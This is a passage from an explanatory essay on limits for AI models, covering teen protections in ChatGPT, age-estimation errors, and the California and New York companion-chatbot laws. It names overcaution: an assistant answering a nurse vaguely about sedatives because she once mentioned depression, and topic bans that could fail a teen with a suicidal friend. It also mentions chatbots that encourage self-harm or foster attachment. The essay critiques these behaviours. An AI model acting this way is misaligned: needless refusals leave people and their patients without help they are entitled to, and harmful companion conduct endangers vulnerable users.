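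An assistant can also cause harm by becoming more cautious because of what it remembers about a user. If a nurse once mentioned a period of depression and the assistant now answers her questions about sedatives more vaguely, her patient could get the wrong dose. A sign that she is in danger now would justify extra caution, but past depression alone would not.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stricter limits for teenagers. ChatGPT switches to a teen version if OpenAI's system estimates that a user is under 18, or if the user gives an age from 13 to 17. This version is supposed to refuse sexual or violent role-play and requests for help with dangerous activities, drug misuse or hiding harm from others. It should also encourage a teenager at risk to involve parents or other trusted adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*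 adds that the model must not use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings.

Some evidence supports the ban on acting like a friend. In the four-week British trial, a friendlier manner made people more attached to a chatbot, though all the participants were adults. Limits on topics are harder to get right. The Associated Press headline on the launch, Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (2026), describes a restriction that could fail a 15-year-old whose friend is suicidal. OpenAI's published principles are better than the headline suggests, because they call for early intervention when a teenager is at risk.

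The rule also has a gap for teenagers, because it assumes that an unknown user is an adult. If the assistant instead treated every unknown user as a possible child, adults would have to prove their age to get ordinary answers, and that proof would loosen a limit. Even a strict rule needs an exception for users when they turn 18.

### Age checks and companion-chatbot laws

Estimating age from behavior spares most people from showing identification, but it mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system recognizes 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It then leaves 10 minors in the adult version and places 90 minors and 45 adults in the restricted version, so a third of the users in the restricted version are adults. A more cautious system would miss fewer minors but restrict more adults, who could correct the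 mistake only by giving the company more personal information.

Lawmakers have concentrated on chatbots that people may treat as companions. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts ordinary customer service bots. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human, the company must disclose that it isn't. The company must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referring at-risk users to crisis services.

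If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The company must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must report each year on their crisis referrals.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reminders during long conversations and a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm. Its definition of a companion includes systems that keep information from earlier sessions to personalize later ones, so memory helps determine which products the law covers.

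None of these rules depends on what the user prefers. Someone who finds crisis referrals patronizing can't remove the company's duty to have a procedure for them. But the procedure can still work badly, and a reminder every three hours is a mild remedy for someone who relies on a chatbot every day. SB 243 also gives its extra protection only to users a company knows are minors, which could discourage companies from finding out users' ages. Another California law, AB 1043, should reduce that problem by requiring operating systems, from January 2027, to send apps a user's age bracket.

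California also considered a much stricter limit, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, arguing that it might amount to a ban on minors using these tools. His concern was reasonable because no company could easily promise that a chatbot would never fail in this way, but that is also a reason to worry about the chatbots teenagers already use.

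### Whose values the limits reflect

Any fixed limit imposes somebody's judgment on people who disagree with it. Personalization was meant to address the "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few raters' tastes shape the assistant, but a company that fixes too much would impose the tastes of a few executives instead. The first tier has the same problem because some governments forbid criticism of their leaders or favorable information about homosexuality, and an assistant that treats every local law as a proper limit would help enforce those bans.

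OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It wrote in March 2026 that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be judging moral questions very broadly. It therefore keeps few hard rules and leaves most behavior adjustable. It publishes the Spec and invites objections, but it decides what to do about them.

An assistant without fixed limits wouldn't be neutral either. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which more RLHF gave models stronger opinions on gun rights and immigration and moved them toward liberal views. Users can argue with a published rule more easily than with a tendency they don't know about. People who find a company's limits intolerable can also look for a model with different limits or none. In 2023, for example, the far-right platform Gab wanted to train a "Christian LLM".

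The objection is weaker against limits that protect other people. Users who want help making a biological weapon may sincerely hold different values, but their potential victims also deserve consideration, and the assistant has no record of the victims' preferences. The objection is much stronger when the limit protects only the user, as with Paul's cocktails. Adults disagree about drinking, risk and how to spend their evenings, so in those cases a warning or a question is usually easier to justify than a refusal. Children and people in an acute crisis are the main exceptions, because what they ask for may not reflect what they would want later.
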